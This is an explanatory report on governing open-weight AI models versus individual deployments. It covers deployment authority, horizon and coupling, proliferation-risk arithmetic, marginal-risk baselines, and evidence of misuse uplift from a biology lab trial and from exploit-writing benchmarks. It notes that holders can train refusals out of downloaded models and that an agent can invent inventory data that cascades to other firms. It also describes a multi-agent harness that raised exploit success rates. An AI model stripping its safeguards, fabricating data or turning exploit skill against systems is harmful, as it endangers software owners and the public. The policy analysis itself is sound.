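# Governing widely held AI models and governing individual AI deployments

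## What is the difference between holding an AI model and running one?

An AI model is stored as a file of numbers. Someone can keep that file on a disk for years, and it will do nothing until a person loads it onto a computer and gives it an input. For the model to do more than produce text or images, a person has to connect its outputs to other software, such as an email account, a company's code or a bank's systems. AI governance, meaning the laws, standards and company rules that aim to keep AI from causing harm, can therefore address either who trains and possesses models or what people set them up to do.

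The distinction matters because two kinds of risk appear to grow in different ways. If a model would help a malicious person do serious harm, the danger grows with the number of people who have it. The damage from an AI system that makes a harmful mistake, or carries out its task in a way nobody wanted, depends instead on how much its operator let it do, how long it ran before anyone checked on it, and which other systems it interacted with.

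### From training to a running system

Current models are neural networks, which consist of layers of simple processing nodes joined by connections. The strength of each connection is a number called a weight. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific survey that grew out of a 2023 summit of governments, describes how developers turn raw data into a product. They first collect and clean the data. In pre-training, they feed the network billions or trillions of examples, and an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the network makes mistakes. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, they refine the model through further training on selected examples or through rewards for good outputs. Developers usually train a model to refuse dangerous requests at this stage. Building a leading model from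 scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, but copying the finished file of weights costs almost nothing.

Running a trained model to produce outputs is called inference. In practice, almost everyone uses a model through a system built around it. Bengio and colleagues give the example of GPT-5, which is a model, and ChatGPT, which is a system that combines several models with a chat window, web access and other software. A system is an agent when its software lets the model use tools to take actions over many steps towards a goal. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), written for the Australian government, describes the loop at the centre of an agent: plan a step, act, observe the outcome, repeat. The model does the planning, and a "harness" turns its outputs into actions and feeds the outcomes back to it. The harness can also include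 checkpoints where a human must approve an action.

A deployment is one running system of this kind, agent or not, together with its model, tools, permissions, task and connections. Both a public chatbot and an agent that only a company's own staff see are deployments. Deployment differs from release, which means giving other people access to the model itself. A developer can release a model without ever running a service with it, or run a model internally for months without releasing it.

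### Who controls what

While a model is closed, its developer keeps the weights and everybody else is a user, sending requests to a service that the developer or a partner runs. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download. Each person or organisation that does so becomes a holder, able to copy, alter and run the model. (Many people call such models "open source", but their developers mostly keep the training data and training code to themselves.)

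Before release, the developer controls the data, the safety training, the tests and the decision to publish, but afterwards it controls very little. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a joint work of the Chinese developer Z.AI and the safety organisation Concordia AI, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out that the developer can no longer watch how people use the model, trace abuse to its source or recall the copies. It can publish a fix for a flaw but cannot make anyone install it. Anyone with a copy can also retrain the model to stop refusing harmful requests.

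Having a model's file isn't enough to run it. Tse and colleagues note that the largest open-weight models take substantial computing power and expertise to run. A holder without the hardware can rent it from a cloud host, which then controls the machines and the customer's account.

The deployer is the person or organisation that runs a deployment and decides what it may do. Dries Buytaert, the founder of the web-publishing software Drupal, discusses this role in *Responsibility follows control* (2026), an essay prompted by that July's dispute over restricting open-weight models. In one of the essay's examples, a model can generate a database command, but whether the command executes depends on the permissions that the agent software, the computer, the network and the database grant. The deployer sets many of those permissions, and chooses what the system logs and when a person must approve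 an action. The user controls the request and its purpose.

In a closed service, one company may fill most of these roles. With open weights, different parties can fill them, or one person can fill nearly all of them. For example, someone who downloads a model and chats with it at home is its holder, deployer and user.

### Authority, horizon and coupling

A deployment's authority is what it can change in the world through its permissions, credentials, money and equipment. An agent that can edit a customer database has more authority than one that can only read it. It also matters whether anybody can undo the change. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) contrasts an agent that commits code to a repository, where engineers can restore the earlier version, with an agent that sends control commands to an industrial chemical process, where they cannot reverse the effects.

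Horizon is how long, or for how many steps, a deployment acts before a human reviews it. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's media and technology regulator, IMDA, describes a range from a person approving every action to the agent finishing its task and someone possibly auditing it later. AI researchers also use the word for a model's ability. The evaluation group METR, for example, publishes "time horizons", which measure the length of task that a model can complete. Here, the deployer chooses the horizon and may require frequent human review even for a very able model.

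Coupling is how readily a fault in one deployment spreads to other systems before anyone can step in. IMDA gives the example of a supply-chain agent that invents an inventory figure, which causes later steps to order far too much stock or too little. If the suppliers use their own agents to respond to orders, the mistake may spread beyond the firm before a manager sees it. Reid and colleagues sort deployments roughly by coupling. In some, one organisation governs every agent. In others, several organisations share an environment under agreed rules. In the most exposed, agents meet on public infrastructure that has no central authority. In more exposed deployments, the deploying firm itself holds fewer of the controls that could stop a failure.

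These three variables are a way to organise the discussion, not an official standard, and recent work uses different categories. IMDA pairs autonomy with "action-space", which it also calls "authority". *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) also has two dimensions, each with five levels. *AI-GRACE* (2026) proposes an "Agent Operating Envelope" that fixes an agent's accounts, tools, counterparties and length of mandate, and has the organisation weigh dependencies before authorising it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) has the longest list: capability, autonomy, access, persistence and strategic competence.

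The overlap is large, but the differences are deliberate. "Autonomy" tends to mix freedom from review with freedom to choose a method. Horizon covers only freedom from review, so it can be counted in hours or steps. The three variables exclude capability because it depends heavily on the model, and the aim is to see how much changes when the model stays fixed.

### Why the same weights can be harmless or dangerous

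Much AI policy is model-level governance, meaning rules triggered by properties of the trained model, such as its results on tests for dangerous abilities or the computing power used to train it (several laws set computing-power thresholds). This approach assumes that training largely fixes what a model can do, so that a developer can test the model before release and learn roughly what others will later be able to do with it.

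*Position: Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026) argues that this assumption is getting weaker. The paper, by researchers at Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI, describes three "non-model gains", meaning increases in ability that do not come from a better base model.

Inference gain comes from using more computing power when the model runs, so that it can work through longer chains of reasoning or try many answers in parallel. Within limits, this lets a small model match a larger one. Goemans and colleagues cite a Qwen model of about four billion weights that performed about as well as OpenAI's larger o3-mini once researchers used a technique for combining many attempts. They also cite DeepSeek-V3.2, an open-weight model that beat the generally stronger Gemini 3 on several tests by generating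 1.5 to 2.5 times as much text. Although these models are now old, it is still true that testing an open-weight model at release with modest computing power can understate what someone who holds the weights will later get from them by using more.

Systems gain comes from better surrounding software: tools, elaborate instructions, teams of agents, or extra training for one narrow use. Google DeepMind's Big Sleep gave a language model tools including a code browser and a debugger, and became the first agent of its kind to find a previously unknown software vulnerability. Goemans and colleagues acknowledge that most products built on models do nothing so striking. The few that do are hard for a developer to foresee, and anyone can copy the method once it is published.

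Asset gain comes from combining a model with something its developer and testers never had, such as classified data on software flaws, government expertise in nuclear physics, or specialised hardware. The evidence is thinnest for this kind of gain because the people who hold such assets do not publish what happens when they connect them to a model. Goemans and colleagues point to research in which specialised data improved performance as much as a thousandfold increase in pre-training compute would have. That shows how much data can matter, but not how much any particular secret would add, and few actors hold such secrets.

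The paper considers the objection that rules are still most effective when applied to the model, because software and extra computing power can only draw out what the base model makes possible. Big Sleep and the other well-known demonstrations all used models at or near the frontier. Goemans and colleagues reply that more people can reach a dangerous outcome as easily accessible abilities improve, even if the very best results still need the very best models. They want other kinds of governance to complement model-level governance rather than replace it.

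The reply is reasonable, but it concedes a good deal. It does not dispute the ceiling described in the objection. They also observe that complex systems can gain more from a strong base model than from a weak one, which makes the choice of model matter more. The reply is about how many people can do something dangerous, so it gives at least as much reason to worry about widely held weights as about individual deployments.

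Non-model gains are only part of why a setting matters. They increase what a system is able to do, but its authority determines what it can affect. A mediocre model with access to a payroll can do damage that a brilliant one in a sealed test environment cannot. Sienicki and Sienicki therefore treat the complete deployed system, including its credentials and tools, as the thing to assess. There is a little direct evidence of how much the set-up matters. *Intent Drift at SME Scale* (2026) examined whether agents in small and medium-sized firms comply with their instructions, and found that the choice of model mattered far less than a configuration decision that firms had probably never consciously made. The paper notes that vendors specify the task precisely when they test a model, while a busy firm may describe the job in a sentence. However, the finding concerns only compliance in one kind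 of business, and does not show what a determined criminal could extract from the weights.

### Three deployments of one model

Suppose a developer publishes the weights of a capable model small enough to run on a good laptop. Three parties download the same file.

| | A: chatbot on a laptop | B: coding agent | C: purchasing agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | None beyond showing text to one person | Write access to one company's code repository | Power to make payments and place orders |
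| Horizon | One reply | One coding task, after which an engineer reviews the changes | Weeks |
| Coupling | None, except through what the reader does | Software that the company builds from the repository | Direct links to other firms' systems |
| Who can stop a fault | The person at the keyboard | The company's engineers | The deployer in part; the other firms for the rest |

In deployment A, a wrong answer has no effect until somebody believes it. Deployment B can break a product, but the repository keeps the old version and a single organisation governs everything involved. If the company let the agent put its changes straight into live use, authority and horizon would both rise without any change to the weights. Deployment C can send money that is hard to recover, and other firms receive its errors as ordinary orders.

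A is clearly the safest in authority, horizon and coupling. But the person running A is also a holder. They may have trained the refusals out of the model and may be asking it for help with a crime, on a machine that no developer or cloud host can see. The relevant quantity is then misuse uplift, which is how much having the model increases a person's ability to do deliberate harm. A related quantity is marginal risk, the risk that the model adds beyond what people could already do with other tools. Neither depends on the chatbot having any permissions, because the person can act on its answers themselves.

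People who agree that settings matter can still disagree about regulation. Tse and colleagues accept that a change of setting can alter a model's risk while its capabilities stay the same. They conclude that open-weight models need stricter thresholds before release, since nobody can know which settings the weights will end up in. Buytaert starts from much the same facts but would place duties on each party at the point it controls. Buytaert would block publication only in rare cases, when a release would make catastrophic harm much easier and a ban would meaningfully reduce the danger.

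The disagreement is about two questions. The first is whether risk depends on how many people hold a capable model or on the authority, time horizon and coupling of the deployments they run. The second is where rules should apply between the training of a model and the actions of a running system.

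## How does risk grow as more people hold a model?

Suppose that n people hold a model, and that each has the same small probability p of causing a catastrophe with it over the next decade. The chance that a given holder does not cause one is 1 − p. If the holders act independently, the chance that none of them does is 1 − p multiplied by itself n times. The chance of at least one catastrophe is whatever remains:

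1 − (1 − p)^n

The risk of a catastrophe grows with the number of holders, even if the risk from each holder stays the same. If each holder independently has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance that at least one does is 9.5% for 1,000 holders, 63% for 10,000, and above 99.99% for 100,000.

When each holder's chance of causing a catastrophe, p, is small, the risk of at least one catastrophe depends almost entirely on n × p, the expected number of catastrophes among n holders. A tenfold cut in p therefore cancels out a tenfold increase in holders. Risk rises nearly in proportion to the number of holders while n × p is well below one, then flattens out as it approaches certainty. If p is 1 in 10,000, halving it cuts the risk among 1,000 holders from 9.5% to 4.9%, but among 100,000 holders it still leaves a 99.3% chance of catastrophe.

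The figure of 1 in 10,000 is only an illustration. The reasoning is older than the debate about AI models, and its best-known versions concern biology, nuclear physics and collective decisions.

### Biotechnology, easy bombs and well-meaning mistakes

In *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, Sotos (2017) calculates how long a civilisation might last once many people can end it. E is the number of people, groups or states with the means to do so, and P is the probability that each one uses those means in a given year. The chance of surviving y years is (1 − P)^(E × y), and the median survival time is about 0.7 ÷ (E × P) years.

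To get a rough value for E, the number of people with the means to end civilisation, Sotos searched PubMed, an index of medical research. Over eight years, papers on genetic techniques carried about 1.56 million author names, of which about 180,000 appeared on five or more papers. If a new technique gave 10,000 such people the means to end civilisation, and each had a 1 in 10 million chance per year of doing so, the chance of civilisation ending within ten years would be about 1%. With a million people and a yearly chance of one in a billion each, civilisation's median survival time would be about 700 years.

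The author count is a reasonable measure of how many people have relevant training, although Sotos acknowledges that far fewer engineer organisms. P is purely an assumption, and a tenfold change in P changes the predicted lifetime tenfold. The model also assumes that every attempt succeeds. It is better evidence for how survival time shrinks as a technology spreads than for any particular number of years.

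The philosopher Nick Bostrom raised a similar worry in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), which imagines that physicists had found a way to make a nuclear bomb from a battery, a metal object and some glass. Almost anybody could then destroy a city, and a few people would, out of hatred, for extortion, under a delusion or just to see what happened. Bostrom calls people who would destroy civilisation even if they would suffer greatly themselves the "apocalyptic residual". The hypothesis is that at some level of technology the devastation of civilisation becomes extremely likely, unless states become far better at preventive policing and at cooperating with one another. Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true.

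The thought experiment adds severity, which the formula does not represent separately. The more destructive each incident is, the fewer people it takes to make the world unsafe. If a team of five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive. If the same team could instead make a pathogen that kills billions from a single release, Bostrom expects that civilisation would fall within a few years.

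In *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation*, Kembery (2024) expected smaller, cheaper and openly available models to put dangerous abilities within reach of a larger number of malicious people, and cited a projection that the cost of training a model to a given level would fall about a thousandfold in five years. If that is roughly right, the number of holders will grow even if nobody publishes weights, because more organisations will be able to train a comparable model themselves.

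The pattern can appear even when nobody is malicious. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, considered a group of people who all want what is best for everyone. Each can take some action alone, and each estimates its value with a random error. If the action is harmful, the person who most overestimates its value is the one who takes it. In 1859, for example, many people could have introduced wild rabbits to Australia, and it took only one landowner who thought a few would do little harm.

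The mathematics is the same, except that p is now the chance that one person wrongly judges the action to be good. In the paper's example, people's errors in judging the action follow a bell curve, and the action's harm equals one standard deviation of those errors. One person then has a 16% chance of making the mistake. The chance that at least one person makes it is about 50% with four people and 58% with five.

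This applies to developers deciding whether to publish weights at least as well as it applies to holders. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a review of policy on open-weight models, found no commonly adopted standard for when or how to release an advanced model. If several developers have comparable models, the most optimistic one decides for everyone. However, developers read each other's test results, so their errors are less independent than in the example. Their decisions also depend on commercial motives as well as honest judgement.

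Bostrom and colleagues propose that people who can each act alone share information, vote, or demand stronger evidence before acting. In one version of their model, each of four people should act only if the estimated benefit exceeds one standard deviation of the estimation error. They admit that the historical evidence for this advice is mixed, since much progress came from people who defied their peers. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, a reply to their paper, develops this objection. Bostrom and colleagues answer that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that earlier societies may have been too conformist for other reasons. The objection is a good one against a general rule of deference, but it is weaker against caution about an irreversible release, because waiting leaves the option of publishing later.

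### Testing the assumptions

Few people want to cause a catastrophe, and fewer are able to. We can split p into the share of holders who would try and the chance that an attempt succeeds. Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual, but gives no data for this. If one holder in a million would try and one attempt in ten succeeds, p is 1 in 10 million. The risk is then only 0.1% with 10,000 holders, but returns to 63% with ten million. The rarity of malice therefore reduces risk greatly when few people hold a model, but much less when anyone can download it.

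Bostrom argues that halving the number of people who want to do harm would cut the risk from such technologies by perhaps only 5% or 10%, because nobody knows how many attackers it would take to devastate civilisation. If that number could lie anywhere across several powers of ten, halving the pool of potential attackers shrinks it by less than a third of one power of ten, which will rarely take it below the number needed. The estimate is a judgement based on this uncertainty, not a measurement. Where a technology still needs rare skills or a particular kind of laboratory, Bostrom agrees that screening the few people involved can help a good deal.

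The formula also treats each new holder as a random draw from the population, but people who want a dangerous tool go looking for it. Suppose 100 people in the world would try to cause a catastrophe with a model, and each has a 1% chance of succeeding. Once all of them have it, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 63%. If they are among the first 10,000 people to download it, the risk rises soon after publication and the next million downloads add nothing to it. In that case download counts are a poor guide to danger, and giving 100,000 vetted people access could be safer than a public release that only 1,000 people notice.

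Saturation is probably less complete in practice, because as the hardware for running large models gets cheaper, more of the people who want to do harm can use a model that has been public for years. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) addresses the related question of when one more risky model adds nothing to what bad actors can already do. They would have to know about the existing model, be able to switch to it easily and gain nothing from using the two together. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues doubt that all three conditions hold, particularly the last, because models with different strengths can be more harmful in combination. Saturation also applies only to deliberate misuse, since each additional careless deployer can still cause an accident.

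Independence fails in several ways, some of which raise the total risk and some of which lower it. One is that the risk from every holder depends on the same uncertain facts. Suppose experts cannot tell whether a model gives real help with a weapon, and p is equally likely to be 2 in 10,000 or zero, an average of 1 in 10,000. With 10,000 holders, the risk is 43% rather than the 63% that independence would give, and it can never exceed 50% with any number of holders. *marginal risk is bs*, a blog post about AI developers rather than holders, compares such linked risks to coins that all land the same way up.

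Differences between individuals, by contrast, raise the risk. If one holder among 10,000 is certain to act and the rest are harmless, the average p is still 1 in 10,000, but catastrophe is guaranteed. Sotos notes that if a single person acquires the skills in order to end civilisation, that person settles the outcome whatever everyone else is like. Bostrom adds that a first attack would introduce the idea to people who had never considered it, which raises p for later holders.

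A shared defence can lower p for everyone at once. If companies that make DNA to order refuse requests for dangerous sequences, they obstruct every holder who needs to buy them, including those who have trained their copy of the model not to refuse. If this cut p from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000, the risk from 10,000 holders would fall from 63% to 9.5%, but it would return to 63% if the number of holders then grew tenfold. To keep the total risk steady, defences have to improve about as fast as the number of dangerous holders grows. Sotos doubts that they reliably will in biology, where defenders must detect an outbreak, identify the agent, and then develop, manufacture and distribute a remedy before the disease takes hold.

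Defenders can hold the model too, and in computer security they have some advantages. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) describe how language models have improved fuzzers, which are programs that feed software unusual inputs to find its flaws. A company can run such tools on its own systems with better access than an intruder has, although the intruder needs only one flaw while the company has to fix them all. Given these advantages, Kapoor and colleagues judged that open models added little risk in automated vulnerability detection. In early 2024 they knew of no case of attackers successfully using open models for this, but models have become far better at the work since. Their conclusion also assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and would pay to use them. Wide access does not help the defence in the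 same way when the victim has no comparable use for the technology, as with sexual images made without the subject's consent.

### Risk compared with what?

Even a well-chosen p would not show how much a particular model matters, since some of those people could have caused the same harm without it. Marginal risk corrects for this by counting only the risk the model adds. Engineers in nuclear energy and transport already used the idea. Kapoor, Bommasani and their co-authors introduced it for open-weight models. They first recommended it in a policy brief, as *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) recounts, and then developed it into a six-step framework.

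An analyst using the framework of Kapoor and colleagues first names a specific threat and the people who would carry it out, then establishes how much risk exists without open models and what defences society already has. The analyst looks for evidence of the risk that open models add only after these steps, then considers how easily defences could adapt and states the assumptions and uncertainties.

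Kapoor and colleagues checked seven studies of misuse against these steps and found six incomplete. They stress that this does not make the six studies wrong, but that the studies alone are not enough to show that open models increase the risk. They did find considerable marginal risk for sexual images of real people, because anyone can adapt an open image model to depict a specific person, and the software runs on an ordinary laptop or phone.

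The result depends heavily on the baseline, which is what people could do without the new model. In the table below, 10,000 people each have a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe once they hold the model. The two rows use different invented figures for the baseline.

| Baseline | Chance per person without the new model | Chance per person that the model adds | Chance that at least one holder causes a catastrophe only because of the model | Overall chance of catastrophe, without → with the model |
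|---|---|---|---|---|
| A world with no AI models | 1 in 100,000 | 9 in 100,000 | 59% | 9.5% → 63% |
| A world with the AI models already available | 9 in 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 9.5% | 59% → 63% |

The same model looks disastrous in the first row and fairly minor in the second, where it raises the overall risk by only 4 percentage points because somebody would probably have caused a catastrophe anyway.

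If the world reached that position through ten releases, each adding 1 in 100,000 to every person's chance of doing harm, the first release would add 9.5 percentage points to the overall risk and the tenth would add only 3.9. Each release gives every holder the same extra ability to do harm, but comparing it only with the situation just before it makes later releases look less dangerous as the total risk rises.

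Critics have made this point without the arithmetic. Bengio and colleagues warned in the 2025 edition of their survey that small marginal risks could accumulate and lead to the release of an unacceptably dangerous technology. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, a workshop paper from the same year, found that developers do not consistently specify which baseline they use. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) urges special care with open weights because an open release raises the baseline permanently, whereas a company can lower it again by withdrawing a closed model. The paper therefore calls judging each open release against the previous one a "slippery slope".

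Developers have nevertheless built such comparisons into their safety policies. Williams and colleagues found that, as of October 2025, at least six of the thirteen organisations with published frameworks referred to marginal risk relative to competitors: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. Anthropic said in its policy that it might lower its required safeguards if a rival passed a danger threshold without equivalent ones, because its own addition to the risk would be small. OpenAI said that it would lower its safeguards only if doing so did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and that it would stay more protective than the rival.

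If a dangerous model is already public, expensive safeguards on a similar one may protect nobody. But Williams and colleagues point out that a company can rarely verify a rival's abilities and safeguards, and that the least careful developer sets the standard for the others. They compare this to the case of a worker who worked at five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two would have caused the same disease. Each mine's operator could say that its negligence made no difference, yet some courts would hold all five liable.

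Comparing a model with existing ones is the right way to find out whether withholding it would prevent harm, so *marginal risk is bs* goes too far in rejecting the concept of marginal risk altogether on the grounds that other people's recklessness does not excuse one's own. But the comparison cannot show whether the total risk is tolerable. That requires a fixed baseline from before such models existed, or an estimate of the total itself. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) accepts marginal risk as a measure but calls for stating the increase in absolute terms, since 5% more deaths from heart attacks is far worse than 5% more from shark attacks.

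Some researchers now estimate both quantities. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) divides attackers by skill, target and method, in scenarios that range from phishing to ransomware against small firms. For each scenario, it estimates the risk if attackers get no significant help from AI and the risk if they all make full use of it. This replaces a single p for everyone with separate estimates for different attackers. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) uses the same two stages and bases its baselines on historical frequencies, case studies and expert review. It notes that the method fits poorly where people lose control of an AI system, because there is no earlier risk of that kind to subtract.

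Comparisons between models are easier to make, and they show the difficulty with baselines. Before OpenAI released the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, it tested the model on practical knowledge relevant to biological weapons. According to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), the model scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model and about level with open models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. By that comparison, the release added little. But the best models on the test scored within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts, which suggests that the release could have looked much worse compared with a world without such models.

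*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) reports that organisations share no common baseline for comparison, whereas most mature safety-critical industries use fixed criteria to judge the risk that remains after precautions. Tse and colleagues would reserve the most intensive checks for open releases that exceed the best closed models. This is a practical way to direct effort, but the threshold rises with every advance in closed models, including models that their developers could later withdraw. They also observe that most evaluations still do not systematically compare a model with existing tools, so for many releases the marginal p is unknown under any baseline.

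## How much do widely held models add to the harm people can do?

Nobody can measure p, the chance that one holder causes a catastrophe, by experiment, but researchers can measure misuse uplift on harmless versions of the steps involved. In biology, they have run trials that randomly assign people to work with or without a model. In computer security, they have mostly tested models alone, reasoning that an agent can now do much of an attacker's work. These tests have no comparison group of people, so they show what a model can do but not how much it adds to what people could do without it.

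### Novices in a laboratory

The largest public trial took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. Over eight weeks, participants worked alone on five tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. They had to measure small volumes of liquid, grow human cells, assemble DNA, produce virus particles and measure RNA. The virus was a stand-in that made cells glow. The researchers set the goals but gave no instructions for reaching them, and participants had to choose their materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones.

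One group of 77 people could use the internet and any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI. The other 76 could use the internet, but with AI tools blocked. The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people with models did so (5.2%), as did five people without them (6.6%), a difference that chance could easily explain.

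The models did seem to help with parts of the work. Among people who had them, 69% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of the others, and they succeeded about six days sooner. The group with models was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. Combining all five tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that a model made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The 95% range around that estimate runs from 0.74, which would mean the models made success less likely, to 2.6.

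The null result on the main measure is weaker evidence than it looks. The researchers had planned for 19% of the internet group and 40% of the model group to finish. So few people in either group finished that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds of finishing. The result probably rules out a very large effect of those models on novices like these, but Hong and colleagues warn against using it as a worst case.

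The work in the trial was easier than a real attempt would be because participants did not have to obtain equipment and materials or join the steps into one project. But other features of the trial probably limited how much the models could help. Participants had four hours of training in using them, and 40% of the model group never uploaded a picture of their work for the model to examine. The models also made mistakes that a novice could not catch. In the DNA task, they often gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong reagents. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

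The effect is much larger on work that needs only a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that novices with models had an accuracy of over 17%, compared with about 5% for novices with only the internet. On a test of practical virology knowledge, models raised the average score from 5% to 28%. Taken with the laboratory trial, this suggests that a lack of hands-on skill, which is hard to convey in text, holds novices back more than a lack of knowledge.

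Developers' own tests have not settled the question. Hong and colleagues describe the earlier hands-on studies, including one by Anthropic, as rare and either short or very small, with ten or fewer participants. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. Those results were a reason for caution, but they do not measure how much the models would help.

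The laboratory trial used closed models, but its results are also relevant to open weights because the participants' models ran without safety classifiers, the separate software that developers use to block dangerous requests and answers. Someone who holds the weights of an equally able model also works without classifiers, whereas a company can switch them back on for the public.

### How quickly a null result goes out of date

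The models in the trial date from mid-2025. Hong and colleagues point out that newer tools built for biology make far fewer errors in analysing genetic sequences, one of the tasks where their participants got stuck. Nobody has published a comparable trial of the models of late 2026, so the size of the change in biology is unknown. Change is better documented in computer security, where researchers have repeated similar tests as new models came out.

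In July 2025, Infosecurity Magazine's *LLMs Fall Short in Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation* reported on a test of 50 models by the security company Forescout. A vulnerability is a flaw in software, and an exploit is a working attack that uses it. On the harder of two exploit-writing tasks, 93% of the models failed. All 16 open-source models did poorly on every task, and Forescout's researchers judged them unsuitable even for basic work on vulnerabilities.

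Ten months later, the best models could write exploits for well over a hundred real flaws. In *ExploitGym*, Wang, Schiller and colleagues (2026) collected 898 vulnerabilities from ordinary programs, the Linux kernel and Google Chrome's JavaScript engine. For each one, they gave an agent the source code, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it. The agent had two hours to write an attack that ran forbidden code and retrieved a secret string, and it scored only if the attack used the given flaw.

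Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 of the 898 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on 120. GPT-5.4 succeeded on 54, and each of the other four models on 15 or fewer. The only open-weight model in the test, Z.ai's GLM-5.1, succeeded on four.

These scores overstate what the models could do against well-protected software, because the researchers turned off standard defences such as the random placement of programs in memory. When they restored the defences and reran the successful tasks, Mythos Preview's total fell to 45 and GPT-5.5's to 21. But the scores understate the models' ability in other ways. Mythos Preview kept finding exploits when it had six hours instead of two. The agents also often broke in through a flaw other than the assigned one, and the scores exclude those attacks. With them included, Mythos Preview retrieved the secret 226 times and GPT-5.5 210 times.

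Several open-weight models have come out since. The table combines scores from Z.ai's page for its newest model, *GLM-5.3*, and from *DoGNAVY-Exploit* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2026). All the scores are for a slightly reduced set of 869 tasks, with a limit of about six hours per task.

| Model | Weights | Appeared (2026) | Tasks solved, of 869 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Closed | April | 129 |
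| Claude Mythos 5 | Closed | June | 247 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Closed | Mid-year | 293 |
| GLM-5.2 | Open | June | 39 |
| Kimi K3 | Open | July | 70 |
| GLM-5.3 | Open | August | 130 |

The comparison is not exact, because different models ran in different agent software and Z.ai adjusted the time limits to allow for how fast each open model produces text. Still, the change within one family of open models is too large for these differences to explain. With two hours per task, GLM-5.1 solved 0.4% of the tasks, GLM-5.2 solved 3% and GLM-5.3 solved 12%. A study of GLM-5.1 in May would have found almost no ability to write exploits, and by the end of August that finding would have badly understated the ability of models anyone could download.

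Z.ai built GLM-5.3 on the same base model as GLM-5.2, and all of the improvement came from post-training. The company wrote that the model's hacking ability grew faster than it had expected. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.ai held back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen the model's safety controls.

The software around a model can raise the score further. Wang, Guo and colleagues built a harness for writing exploits in which one agent proposes several lines of attack, others try them in parallel and a shared memory records what has failed. GLM-5.2 had solved 39 tasks in a general-purpose coding harness. It solved 79 in the new one, even though the team ran it on only 225 tasks, chosen by their own experts. GLM-5.3 went from 130 to 157 on a selection of 485 tasks. The attempts cost about $21 per task with GLM-5.3, compared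 with $35 for GPT-5.5 in its usual harness and about $147 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Some of the improvement may come from extra time, since the team allowed eight hours per task. But the design also matters, because successes fell from 30 to 18 when the team removed the parallel attempts in a separate test on 40 tasks.

### How far open-weight models trail closed ones

The usual way to measure the lag is to take a leading open-weight model, find the earlier closed model that performed about as well, and count the months between their releases. *Beyond the Binary* cites a 2024 estimate by the research group Epoch AI that put the lag at 5 to 22 months, depending on the task.

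The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) made a more recent estimate for hacking in July 2026. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts leading open-weight models 4 to 7 months behind the frontier, down from the 6 to 10 months AISI had measured for models released between January and September 2025. The 4-month figure comes from 70 short tasks, ranging in difficulty from the level of a technically minded beginner to that of an expert with a decade of experience. On these tasks, GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older.

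The higher figure comes from a longer test called The Last Ones, in which an agent attacks a simulated company network in 32 steps. A human expert would need about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was released almost seven months earlier. AISI gives this result less weight because it has fewer tests of this kind. It also thinks it slightly underestimated the open models, since it made no special effort to get their best performance.

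GLM-5.3 is newer than that estimate, and its ExploitGym score suggests a similar lag. In August it did about as well as GPT-5.5 had in April, a lag of four to five months depending on whether one counts to Z.ai's announcement or to the publication of the weights. Z.ai ran the test on its own model, but outside tests give its figures some support. The UK institute and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested two other open models on a different exploit-writing benchmark. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports scores of 32% for Kimi K3 and 24% for GLM-5.2. Z.ai's page gives almost exactly the same numbers for both, and 54% for GLM-5.3.

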